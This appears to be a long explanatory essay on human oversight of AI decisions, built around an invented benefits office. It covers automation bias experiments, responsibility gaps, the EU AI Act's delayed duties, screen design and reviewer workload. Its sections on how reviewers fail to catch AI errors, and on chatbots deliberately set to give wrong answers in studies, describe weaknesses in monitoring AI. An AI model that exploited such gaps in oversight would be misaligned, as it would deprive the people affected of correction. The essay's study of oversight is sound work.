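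They may still miss the disaster, however. Margondai and colleagues cite research showing that the longer people monitor a system that seldom fails, the worse they get at it. If the benefits office's AI were right 99.9% of the time, a caseworker would have to find two mistakes among 2,000 files. A fixed limit that blocks any dose above a safe maximum would probably catch more overdoses than a tired doctor. The possibility of rare failures therefore justifies automatic limits and a person to handle the cases they stop, but it doesn't justify asking someone to approve every case. Margondai and colleagues propose that regulators set measurable standards, such as the share of errors that the person and the system together must detect, instead of just requiring a person to be present.

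The last reply is that an AI repeats an error in every similar case, while ten separate caseworkers would not. Suppose an update makes the office's AI wrongly refuse the benefit to 60 more self-employed applicants a month. Overall accuracy falls by only three percentage points, which a manager might not notice, but a whole group of people lose their income at once and would be refused again if they reapplied.

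This is probably the best argument for keeping people involved even when the AI is more accurate, but it doesn't show that each caseworker needs the final say. Each of ten caseworkers would see about six of the wrong refusals a month, mixed in with 194 other files, and might attribute them to bad luck. A team leader who monitors all the refusals is much more likely to notice that most of the new ones went to self-employed people. A second AI would be a cheaper check, but it might share the first one's mistake, which is why Vaccaro and colleagues don't fully trust their own auditing agent. The office therefore needs caseworkers to redo a sample of files without the AI, which also keeps them in practice in case they have to take over.

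## Assigning responsibility before the system is used

Suppose the faulty update goes live, and in its first month the office wrongly refuses 60 self-employed applicants. The developer wrote the update, a systems manager installed it, the head of the office chose the AI, and ten caseworkers signed the refusal letters. If the office only asks who was responsible once a newspaper calls, it will probably settle on the caseworkers, because their names are on the letters. It would do better to decide beforehand what each person has to do and give them the power to do it. Some philosophers doubt that this can always work, because they think some of the harm an AI causes is nobody's fault.

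### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" to the debate about machines in 2004. He argued that the maker or operator of a machine is normally responsible for what it does because they control it. A machine that keeps learning during use weakens that control, because its behaviour depends on what it has encountered since it was made, and neither its maker nor its operator can predict it. If people can fairly be blamed only for what they control, nobody can fairly be blamed for some of the harm such a machine does.

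Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in 2007. He imagined an autonomous weapon that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned that it could pick wrong targets. The commander deployed it but did not choose the target. Punishing the machine makes little sense. Sparrow thought a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that using such a weapon would be wrong.

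The usual reply is that somebody chose to use the machine. A man who lets a vicious dog loose in a park can be blamed when it bites a child, even if he couldn't foresee which child it would bite. Similarly, the head of the benefits office knows that about 200 of the AI's recommendations are wrong each month, though not which ones. If she accepted that figure when she bought the system, she can hardly plead ignorance when one of the wrong recommendations is about a plumber with three children.

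This reply is convincing for kinds of harm that the person who chose the system knew about or should have found out about, but it is weaker for failures that nobody had reason to expect. Suppose the head tested the AI on two years of old files and asked the developer about every group of applicants she could think of, and the system still misread the records of people who had changed their names abroad. She would then be blamed for bad luck. The same problem arises without AI, since a bridge can collapse for a reason that no engineer could have known. Someone still has to explain what happened and put it right, and Baum and colleagues would give that duty to the person in charge even though she isn't at fault.

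So real responsibility gaps are probably rarer than Matthias and Sparrow feared. A more common problem is that nobody can establish who made the choice. The developer says that the office set the thresholds. The head of the office says that a government contract left her only one product to buy. The ministry says that no office had to use it. All three may be telling the truth. Saying that somebody chose is a good answer only if that person can be identified, which is a reason to record their name, and what they knew, on the day they choose.

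### Moral crumple zones

In practice, someone usually gets blamed before long. Elish argued that in an automated system this is the human operator. She called the operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, because the blame the operator takes protects the technology and the company behind it.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and two co-pilots suddenly had to fly by hand while the captain was on his rest break. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. A stall warning sounded for almost a minute, but he kept pulling, and the plane hit the water less than five minutes after the autopilot switched off.

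The co-pilots made serious mistakes, but the autopilot normally flew this part of the journey, and neither man had trained to fly by hand at that height. The warning also misled them. It went silent when the measured speed fell so low that the computer rejected the reading, and it started again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. Elish complained that public accounts concentrated on the pilots' errors and paid much less attention to the people who had designed this division of labour, in which the automation did the easy flying and the pilots took over at the worst moment.

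A caseworker can end up in a similar position without any emergency. For three years the AI reads the files and she signs, and she loses the habit of working out an applicant's income herself. Then an update goes wrong and the AI starts making bad recommendations. She had the formal authority to refuse every one of them, so the office can truthfully say that each decision was hers.

In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, only the participants with a single action to choose from felt less responsible for the final crash, and only they decided more accurately in the earlier flights. Faas and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between safety and responsibility.

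However, the gain in accuracy came largely from the experiment's design. In the flights used to measure accuracy, the simulated AI never greyed out the right action, so anyone left with a single option only had to click it. A real AI would sometimes leave only a wrong option, and its user would then crash a drone she might otherwise have saved.

The last flight is more revealing. Since every action led to a crash, participants with six actions had no more real influence over the outcome than participants with one. They just had more buttons, and they felt more responsible. Here felt responsibility came apart from actual responsibility, at least on the condition of control. (The measure was crude. Participants rated one statement, "I was responsible for the crash of the drone," which could mean that they caused it or that they deserved blame.)

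Faas and colleagues warn designers against "pseudo-choices", which give a person something to click but no way to prevent the harm. The last flight in their study suggests why these are dangerous. If an organisation adds an override button that cannot prevent the harm, staff may still sincerely blame themselves.

The responsibility that the single-action group gave up also didn't clearly shift to anyone else. Its members did not hold the drone's developer significantly more responsible than the other groups did. The paper is inconsistent about the AI's responsibility. Its abstract reports no change between groups, but its results section reports a significant difference between the groups with one and six actions.

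### Tracking and tracing

If neither a signature nor a feeling shows who is responsible, an organisation needs some other test. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed one in 2018. They held that people have meaningful control over an automated system if it meets two conditions, called tracking and tracing. As Baum and colleagues explain them:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that it would behave differently if those reasons were different.
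- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and is in a position to bear moral responsibility for it.

A system could meet both conditions without a person watching it or intervening in each case. Having a caseworker sign every letter does not ensure that the system meets either condition.

The benefits office can test tracking directly by copying old files, changing one fact in each copy, and running the copies through the AI again. If the rules count childcare costs, adding £300 of childcare should turn some refusals into grants, but changing the postcode should not affect any decision.

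Passing this test isn't enough, because a system can respond to immediate reasons and still miss broader ones. Baum and colleagues describe a self-driving car that brakes for every pedestrian and yields at every junction, but ignores its driver's plan to arrive home safely rather than quickly. The AI in the benefits office might likewise apply every income threshold correctly, but refuse a woman whose stay in intensive care made her miss a 14-day deadline. Refusing her would not serve the deadline's purpose, which is to clear out abandoned applications.

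A manager can explain this purpose to a new caseworker and ask whether she sees why it matters. Baum and colleagues point out that people cannot rely on such a conversation with an AI agent, which also has no professional training to fall back on. People therefore have to write out the purposes in advance. Their point is about agents, but it seems equally true of a system that only makes recommendations.

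The condition also does not specify whose reasons count. The head of a benefits office under pressure to save money might prefer an AI that refuses doubtful cases, and such an AI would track her reasons very well. But the reasons that matter there are mainly those in the law, which entitles people to benefits. Someone other than the person who has to balance the budget should therefore decide what the AI treats as relevant.

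The tracing condition is harder for the office to meet because it requires one person who understands enough to answer for the system. The caseworkers know the applicants and the rules but not how the AI works, while the developer's engineers may never have read the rules on self-employment. The head of the office has only signed a contract and seen a demonstration. Together they may know everything that matters, but none of them knows enough alone. The best candidate is the team leader who monitors refusals, and she could qualify if the developer gave her the system's error rates for each group of applicants.

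Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's software and compliance teams on recruitment tools built around another company's language model. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, they argue that the developer of such a tool may be unable to get the technical information it needs about the model, and that its customers may then struggle to oversee the tool. Under the AI Act, the developer of the finished high-risk system is responsible for its compliance, even if its supplier is the reason it lacks information. If a developer says its supplier won't provide the information, the team leader should count that as a reason not to buy.

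### What the AI Act requires, and when

The AI Act divides oversight duties between the developer and the deploying organisation. It doesn't bind the invented office, which is British. A similar office in Dublin or Lyon would very likely fall under the Act's strictest rules, because Annex III lists deciding who is eligible for public benefits as a high-risk use.

Article 14 deals with how the system is built. The developer must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. It can build safeguards into the system or specify safeguards for the deploying organisation to put in place. The people who oversee the system must be able, as far as is appropriate, to:

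- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of their own tendency towards automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system at all
- interrupt it safely

Article 26 requires the deploying organisation to follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. To the extent that it controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use and tell the developer if it has reason to think the system poses a risk. When it uses an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about people, it must tell those people.

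The two articles depend on each other, because an overseer needs software that lets her reverse an output, as well as training and a manager who doesn't question her every time she reverses one. Both articles place their duties on organisations, so being the assigned overseer doesn't by itself make a caseworker personally liable under them.

These rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a few days earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include access to essential services (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028.

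One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated). By October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Until they finish, developers have no official benchmark for what "effectively oversee" means in practice.

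Some offices will have even longer to comply. A high-risk system already in use before the start date is exempt from the rules unless its design changes significantly, although public authorities and their suppliers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The office in Lyon could therefore install its AI in November 2027, leave the design unchanged, and use it for more than two and a half years before Articles 14 and 26 applied.

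The European Union also relaxed a duty that covers all AI systems, including low-risk ones. Organisations used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Now they only have to take measures to support that understanding, without guaranteeing that any individual reaches a particular level. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that people who oversee high-risk systems must still be competent, but that requirement comes from Article 26, so it is postponed too.

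### Oversight as an excuse

In a 2022 article, Ben Green reported survey findings that people largely can't do the oversight that policies expect of them, and argued that such policies can do harm. He argued that a promise of human review makes it easier for a government agency to adopt a poor algorithm and lets the agency "shirk accountability for any harms that result" (quoted in Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026, *Humanwashing*). On this view, a law that requires oversight can itself create a moral crumple zone, because it moves the blame from the officials who bought the algorithm to front-line staff who were never likely to catch its mistakes.

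Green wants institutions to do much of the work that these policies assign to individuals. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The agency could proceed only if the public, or a body accountable to it, reviewed and approved the justification.

In the benefits office, the caseworkers and the AI together do slightly worse than the AI alone. If the head had to publish that result, she could not also reassure applicants that her staff would catch the AI's mistakes. She would have to change the review or defend the AI on its own record.

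Green's proposal also has problems. The office can't measure how well caseworkers review the AI until some of them have tried it, so the scheme would need to allow trials. A committee can also approve an 80-page justification as carelessly as a caseworker approves a file. And reviewing individual cases may still be useful, since these caseworkers are good at spotting mistakes about self-employed applicants. Still, the scheme gives the decision to people who can reject the whole system, before it has harmed anyone.

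Wilson and colleagues object to the phrase "human in the loop" and call its loose use "humanwashing", by analogy with companies that advertise themselves as greener than they are. They argue that the phrase makes literal sense in robotics, where sensors send data to a controller, the controller moves a machine, and the sensors detect the result. A person in that loop sees what her commands do, whereas a caseworker who refuses an application usually sends a letter and hears nothing more.

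They also point to legal incentives to exaggerate the human role. A draft EU law on liability for AI, which the European Commission has since withdrawn, would have excluded systems in which a person played a part. A company could therefore have gained from saying its product had a human in the loop without explaining what the human did.

Wilson and colleagues' essay is an argument rather than a survey, so it can't show how common humanwashing is. It also overreaches in places, such as when it cites Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 meta-analysis to suggest that better models may lead to worse outcomes. An office can do worse than its AI would alone and still make fewer mistakes than it did before it had the AI.

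Their practical advice is good, though. They suggest asking, whenever someone mentions a human in the loop, what effect that human has on the decisions and what evidence there is of it. An office can ask the same about each person it plans to give a duty to.

### A responsibility chart for the benefits office

The office should assign each duty on the responsibility chart to someone who could carry it out on an ordinary working day without anyone's permission. If nobody could, the office has to give someone that power or do without the AI. A committee shouldn't hold a duty, because each member can assume that another is dealing with it. The chart below lists posts, but the office's own copy would name the person responsible for each duty and a deputy.

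| Duty | Who holds it | Power it requires | At fault if, for example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose whether to use the AI, and record why | Head of the office | To refuse or end the contract | She starts without testing it on the office's own files |
| Disclose the AI's known weaknesses and warn of changes | Developer's product manager | To see error rates and delay an update | He knows that it misjudges irregular income and doesn't mention it |
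| Set out what the benefit is for and which facts count | Policy lead, who has no savings target | To have the AI's criteria changed | She forgets applicants who miss a deadline because they are in hospital |
| Accept or reject updates | Systems manager | To keep the old version running | He installs an update without trying it on old files |
| Set caseloads | Operations manager | To add staff or reduce the number of files | He knows that nobody has time to read the files and changes nothing |
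| Decide each application | Caseworker | To override the AI and hold back a letter | She misses something that a careful colleague would have seen |
| Monitor refusals and suspend the AI | Team leader | To switch off recommendations the same day | She sees refusals jump for one group and waits for the quarterly meeting |
| Correct wrong decisions | Appeals officer | To reverse a decision and order back payments | She corrects one case and doesn't look for others like it |

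The faulty update shows how the chart would work. If the systems manager installed it without testing it on old files, most of the blame is his. If he did test it, but the developer had kept quiet about a change to how the AI treats irregular income, most of the blame moves to the product manager. The team leader could have noticed after a week or two that refusals of self-employed applicants had jumped, so she shares the blame for the later refusals if she did nothing. A caseworker has to explain the six or so letters she signed, but she is at fault only where the mistake was plain from the file. If all of them did their jobs properly and the fault still got through, nobody deserves blame, but the head of the office still has to explain the refusals to 60 people and make sure they get their money.

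The chart is reliable only if people actually hold the powers it lists for them. Suppose the head wants to end the contract after the faulty update, and the ministry tells her that she can't. Then she never had the power to choose the AI, and the ministry official who has it should replace her in the first row.

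## Designing the moment of decision

Under the responsibility chart, a caseworker is at fault if she misses something a careful colleague would have seen. What she notices depends partly on how her screen is laid out. If it opens with "REFUSE" in red and the bank statements are three clicks away, even careful caseworkers will miss things, and whoever chose that layout shares the blame.

### How automation bias works

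Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, according to a definition by Mosier and colleagues quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of AI advice in hiring. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong output, as when a caseworker signs the AI's mistaken recommendation to refuse a plumber's claim. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, as when the AI's summary leaves out the plumber's disabled child, who would entitle him to more money, and the caseworker doesn't check. Errors of omission are harder to prevent because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

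An error of commission can begin before the caseworker opens the file. She reads the recommendation first, then reads the file with that conclusion in mind and stops once she has found enough to support it. A full check takes several minutes and nine times out of ten would only confirm the AI's answer, so after a few months she has learned that checking is seldom worth the time.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment that deliberately built up this kind of trust. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experience clearly wasn't enough protection,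 though the effects may be smaller in real clinics because the AI in the experiment was simulated and wrong unusually often.

Numbers can bias a decision through anchoring, people's tendency to keep their estimates close to the first figure they see. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guess was 25 percent when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45 percent when it stopped at 65. An AI's figure is usually much better evidence than a wheel spin, so it is harder to set aside when it is wrong.

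An exact figure may also look more reliable than it is. "Monthly income: £1,043.17" suggests careful calculation. The arithmetic may be correct even if the AI has counted a transfer from the plumber's savings as earnings. Fluent text could have a similar effect, since people often take confident prose as a sign of competence. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes this effect as plausible but reports finding no study that tested it directly.

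### What recent experiments found

Researchers in Beijing measured automation bias in a crossover study. Forty clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments in 200 MRI scans twice, once with an AI's diagnoses and once without, with a 14-day break in between. Their accuracy was 87.2% without the AI and 96.4% with it. They made 290 mistakes with the AI, and in 132 of these (45.5%) the AI was wrong and the same clinician read the scan correctly without it. The researchers attributed all 132 to automation bias.

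The harm was smaller than that percentage suggests. With the AI, clinicians also corrected 833 wrong readings, more than six for each of the 132 they changed from right to wrong. The study's figures imply that the AI alone was right on about 91% of the readings, so clinicians and AI together did better than either alone. Some of the 132 errors may also reflect ordinary inconsistency. When both the AI and the clinician's unaided reading were wrong, clinicians still got the scan right more than a third of the time in the round with the AI, so people evidently change their minds about hard scans even without good advice.

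| Clinicians | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with AI | Seconds per scan alone | Seconds per scan with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports medicine experts | 96.5% | 98.2% | 8.8 | 8.4 |
| Sports medicine trainees | 89.8% | 96.2% | 14.9 | 10.3 |
| Other orthopaedic doctors | 79.0% | 95.5% | 16.1 | 8.9 |

Those who knew least about these injuries gained most, and they nearly halved their reading time. All 20 clinicians interviewed afterwards denied that the AI had misled them, and one said its mistakes were obvious. An office will therefore learn little by asking its caseworkers whether they rely on the AI too much.

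Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call it "cognitive surrender" when someone adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish this from cognitive offloading, in which a person strategically hands over part of a task, as with a calculator. They used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. The best-known puzzle of this kind asks what a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. (Many people answer ten cents, but it is five.)

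In the first experiment, 359 people each solved seven puzzles, and about two-thirds of them could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those who had it solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They opened it for just over half the puzzles, and when they did, they followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. They were also more confident than people without it, even though about half its answers were wrong.

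"Surrender" is a strong word for this, because Shaw and Nave counted every wrong answer that a person followed as surrender and couldn't see how hard the person had thought first. Many people would have given the tempting wrong answer without the chatbot, so the drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. If people kept behaving the same way, they would gain from the chatbot as long as it was right on more than about 36% of the puzzles. With a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, they would solve about 67%. Relying on a good AI is often sensible, but people who rely on it this much won't catch many of its mistakes.

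In a later experiment with 450 people, some earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each right answer and learned at once whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. A benefits office would struggle to give such quick feedback, because it often finds out that a decision was wrong months later, if at all. Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents the research as important for anyone who manages people, but it tested people on short puzzles, which are very different from casework.

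Doctors can also be misled when they are free to ignore the AI. A trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors six written cases in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult correct recommendations from ChatGPT, while the others could consult recommendations containing deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%. About 70% of the doctors consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

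Every group in that trial used AI, so it shows that bad advice is worse than good advice, but not whether it is worse than no advice. Everyone also took the course, so the trial can't show how much the course helped. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong advice lowered accuracy below a baseline without AI.

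### What a better screen has to achieve

A screen that makes caseworkers more suspicious of the AI will help them catch its mistakes, but it will also lead them to reject some good advice. The office can calculate this trade-off. If a new screen makes caseworkers override one percentage point more of the 1,800 right recommendations, it adds 18 wrong decisions a month. To offset these, caseworkers would have to catch nine percentage points more of the 200 wrong recommendations.

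The trade-off is much better for self-employed applicants. The AI is right in 140 of their cases and wrong in 60, so a gain of about 2.3 points on the cases it gets wrong makes up for a loss of one point on the cases it gets right. The office should therefore slow caseworkers down mainly where the AI is more often wrong.

People overseeing an AI would probably prefer to check selected decisions rather than every one. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran four workshops in which people with experience in the subject had 20 minutes to check how an AI had graded 82 test answers, or under 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they looked for the AI's known weaknesses or concentrated on borderline cases.

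A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they accept an answer. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three with 199 people: making them decide first, making them wait for the AI's answer, and showing the answer only on request. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on wrong AI answers compared with showing an answer and an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, and those who enjoy hard thinking benefited more than others.

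Researchers have since recommended more remedies than they have tested. The reviews covered by *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* mostly present remedies as recommendations or design principles, without evaluating how well they work. The evidence for the options below is therefore uneven, and for some the best evidence comes from experiments designed to test something else.

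### Recording a judgement first

If the caseworker records her own decision before she sees the AI's recommendation, the recommendation can't anchor her decision and works as a second opinion. The office also gets a record of how well she decides alone.

It is less clear whether she will make good use of the second opinion. The doctors in Bentegeac and colleagues' trial answered first, then ignored many good corrections from the AI, and may have been too attached to their own answers. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' trial also answered first, but they often gave up right answers when the AI disagreed. Neither trial had a group that saw the AI's answer first, so the trials can't show what effect the order had.

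The trial of a customised GPT-4 found similar accuracy whether people decided before or after seeing the AI's answer. Accuracy alone is therefore not a strong reason to make everyone decide first.

It also takes a lot of staff time. If it adds four minutes to each file, 2,000 files take an extra 133 hours a month, nearly a full-time post. Doing it only for the 200 self-employed applicants would take about 13 hours.

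### AI on request

A caseworker who has to ask for the AI's recommendation has a chance to read the file first, and she can skip the AI when the answer is obvious. This takes less work than making her record a decision every time, and is probably less annoying.

But Shaw and Nave's participants and the doctors in Pakistan got the AI's advice only when they chose to consult it, and many still followed its mistakes. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who trusted AI more opened the chatbot more often and were more likely to follow its errors. In their second, people who had opened it at most once did about equally well whether it was right or wrong, but they also missed the help it could have given them.

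Asking also depends on having a doubt. A caseworker who is confidently wrong about the plumber has no reason to press the button. One who has 40 files left may press it every time, in which case the button adds a step with little benefit.

### Explanations

The usual argument for explanations is that a caseworker can spot a bad reason more easily than a bad conclusion. If the AI recommends refusing a plumber's application without giving a reason, she has to redo the whole case to check the recommendation. If the reason given is that he earns too much, she can go straight to his income.

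Language models can also write convincing reasons for wrong answers, so an explanation can persuade the decision-maker when it shouldn't. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Pooled experiments haven't settled whether explanations reduce this bias either.

The content of an explanation probably matters more than whether one is given. The same review reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify, which suggests judging an explanation by how much checking time it saves. A paragraph on the importance of accurate income reporting saves none, but a list of the payments that make up the £1,043.17, each linked to the bank statement, could cut a ten-minute check to one minute. However, the links show only what the AI used, so they do little to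 prevent errors of omission.

### Stated uncertainty

Many AI systems calculate how likely each answer is but show only the most likely one. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, gives the example of a blood cell that a system rates 52% likely to be one type and 48% likely to be another. The type may affect whether the patient is diagnosed with cancer, but a doctor who sees only the first answer doesn't learn that the second was almost as likely. Stated confidence must be calibrated to be useful, meaning that answers given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Gitau notes that medical image models tend to be overconfident.

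The knee study gives reason not to expect too much from this. Its screen already showed the AI's confidence, colour-coded and based on how often it had been right at that level in earlier scans. The clinicians had also seen examples of its mistakes and been told not to rely on it completely, especially when its confidence was low. They still made those 132 errors, and in part of the range where the AI was uncertain, they did worse with it than without it.

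An alternative is to hide the AI's answer when it is likely to mislead. The Beijing researchers estimated that this would have reduced automation bias by 41.7%, but they only simulated it, by substituting each clinician's unaided reading. They also chose which answers to hide from the same data, which probably made the estimate too high. Another simulation, *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, found that hiding poor predictions helped when the person was more accurate than the AI, but showing everything was better when the AI was more accurate.

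Caseworkers who see the recommendations about self-employed applicants decide 89% of these cases correctly, even though 30% of the recommendations are wrong. Caseworkers working alone are usually right 85% of the time. Unless they do much better than that on these files, the office should delay the recommendations rather than hide them.

### Counter-arguments and alternatives

When an AI gives a caseworker a single verdict, the caseworker has only one idea to test. A doctor who sees three possible diagnoses has to compare them. But a list adds little when the caseworker's only options are "grant" and "refuse", so the AI could instead give the best case against its own recommendation.

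Counter-arguments can change people's minds, as they did in the Japanese trolley experiment. But the AI in the office is usually right, so most counter-arguments would favour the wrong decision. Recchia and colleagues found no overall advantage in showing people arguments for both answers.

Suppose an AI gives caseworkers 2,000 recommendations a month, of which 200 are wrong. If counter-arguments lead caseworkers to catch 50% of the wrong recommendations instead of 40%, but to accept 93% of the right ones instead of 95%, they will catch 20 more errors a month and reject 36 more correct recommendations. A short list of facts that don't fit the recommendation might cause fewer of these mistaken rejections, because the list would be empty in most ordinary cases. The AI would still have to recognise those facts.

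### Written reasons

Many organisations ask for a written reason only when someone overrides the AI. This gives managers something to review but makes disagreement slower than agreement. A busy caseworker with a mild doubt can accept the recommendation in one click or spend five minutes on a form. Gitau proposes that doctors explicitly confirm AI recommendations on the record and that designers make disagreement easy.

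If a caseworker has to give a reason whether she agrees or disagrees with the AI, agreeing is no longer easier. She also has to find something in the file that supports her decision, and may notice that nothing does. *Check the box!* provides some indirect support for this from hiring. It found that how intensively people verified an AI's preselection of candidates influenced the quality of their decisions. But people can write reasons without verifying anything. After a week, many caseworkers would probably paste in "income exceeds limit" without reading the file, and some would ask a chatbot to write the reason.

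Writing a reason for each file, at one minute each, takes 33 hours a month for about 2,000 files. It may work better to ask the caseworker to click on the document or payment that decided the case. That takes seconds, and she has to open the file to do it. But she could still click on the first payment she sees, and a written reason would be easier to send to an applicant who asks why they were refused.

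### Two screens for the same plumber

Suppose the benefit has an income limit of £1,000 a month. The plumber earned £743.17 in March and moved £300 from his savings into his current account to pay for a van repair. The AI counts the transfer as income, so it puts his total at £1,043.17 and recommends refusing him.

On the first screen, the caseworker sees "REFUSE, 94% confidence" in large red letters. Below it are the applicant's income, the limit and a well-written paragraph explaining why he doesn't qualify. His bank statements are in another tab. A large button says "Confirm", and a small grey link opens an override form that requires at least 50 words. She will probably compare the two numbers, see that one is bigger and confirm within a minute. If something bothers her, she has to find the statements herself and then fill in the override form.

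The second screen opens with the payments into his account. Because he is self-employed, it doesn't show a recommendation yet. She ticks the payments that count as income and chooses "grant" or "refuse". The AI's recommendation appears only after she has chosen, with a note that it is right in about 70% of self-employed cases. The screen also marks where she and the AI disagree. The AI counted £300 on 12 March as income and she didn't. She opens that entry, sees that the money came from his own savings and keeps her decision. The buttons for granting and refusing are the same size, and whichever she uses, she also clicks on the payment that decided the case.

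The comparison could also correct her. If she had overlooked a cash payment from a customer, the screen would mark it, giving her a specific entry to check instead of a general reason to doubt herself. This might make caseworkers less likely to stick to their first answers than the doctors in Bentegeac and colleagues' study were, though nobody has tested this screen.

For an applicant with one employer and three clear payslips, the second screen shows the recommendation immediately, with each figure linked to its payslip. The caseworker may well approve these cases almost as quickly as on the first screen, and she will miss some mistakes. The office accepts this so that she has time for the plumber's application.

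Both screens fail if the important fact isn't in the file. If the plumber has a second bank account that nobody asked about, the caseworker and the AI can agree on an income that is too low. The second screen could list the documents the AI looked for and didn't find, but someone at the office would first have to think to include a second account.

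## Giving reviewers time, skill and authority

On the better of the two screens, a caseworker decides the plumber's case before she sees the AI's recommendation, which adds about four minutes. If she has less than four minutes for the whole file, she will tick a few payments, choose whatever looks likely and sign. A good screen helps only reviewers who have time to use it, are free to disagree with the AI's recommendation and have enough practice to know when they should.

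### How many reviewers 2,000 cases need

Suppose a proper review of one application takes 12 minutes on average. Then 2,000 applications a month take 400 hours. After leave, meetings, training and phone calls, a full-time reviewer has perhaps 120 hours a month for reviewing, so the office needs four reviewers. If its ten caseworkers share the work instead, each has to keep 40 hours a month free for it. Three reviewers would have 10.8 minutes for each file, and one would have 3.6 minutes, enough to read the recommendation and perhaps one payslip.

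Four reviewers have 480 hours between them, which leaves 80 to spare. A manager looking for savings will notice those spare hours first, but they allow one reviewer to be ill for half the month without the others having to rush.

Some files need more time than others. The office could give each of the 200 self-employed applicants 30 minutes and each of the other 1,800 applicants 10 minutes. That also comes to 400 hours, but reviewers spend more time on each case in the group where the AI's error rate is highest.

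The harm from overwork may not appear in the error rate. With enough time, the caseworkers accept 95% of right recommendations and catch 40% of wrong ones, so they get 1,790 decisions right a month. Suppose one rushed reviewer handles the same cases, accepting 99% of the right recommendations and catching only 10% of the wrong ones. She gets slightly more decisions right, 1,802, because she has almost stopped deciding and the AI is usually right. A manager who looked only at accuracy might conclude that the other posts were unnecessary. But she signs 180 of the AI's mistakes a month, compared with 120 before, and would be unlikely to notice a faulty update to the AI.

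Patients suing the American insurer Cigna allege a far faster pace, with a system called PxDx letting its doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*. Cigna is contesting the case. On 30 October 2026, the patients asked a California federal court to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people, according to Hoff (2026) in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*.

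### The nH Predict case

Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of Medicare, the public health insurance for older and disabled Americans. After a hospital stay, many members go to a nursing home to recover, and the insurer is supposed to pay while they need daily skilled care, typically for up to 100 days. A company called NaviHealth manages these stays for several insurers. Its software, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with those of similar people in a database of 6 million, then estimates how long the patient will stay.

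Ross and Herman (2023), reporters for the health news site STAT, described the case of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old in Wisconsin with a shattered shoulder. In 2019, nH Predict estimated that she would be ready to leave in 16.6 days. A NaviHealth medical director cited this estimate in asserting that she no longer qualified, and two days later, on the 17th day, her insurer stopped paying. Notes from that month recorded that she couldn't dress or use the bathroom without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of treatment.

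Walter's insurer was Security Health Plan, and UnitedHealth Group didn't buy NaviHealth until May 2020, so her case isn't evidence of what UnitedHealth did. But it does show that the estimate could become part of a doctor's reasons.

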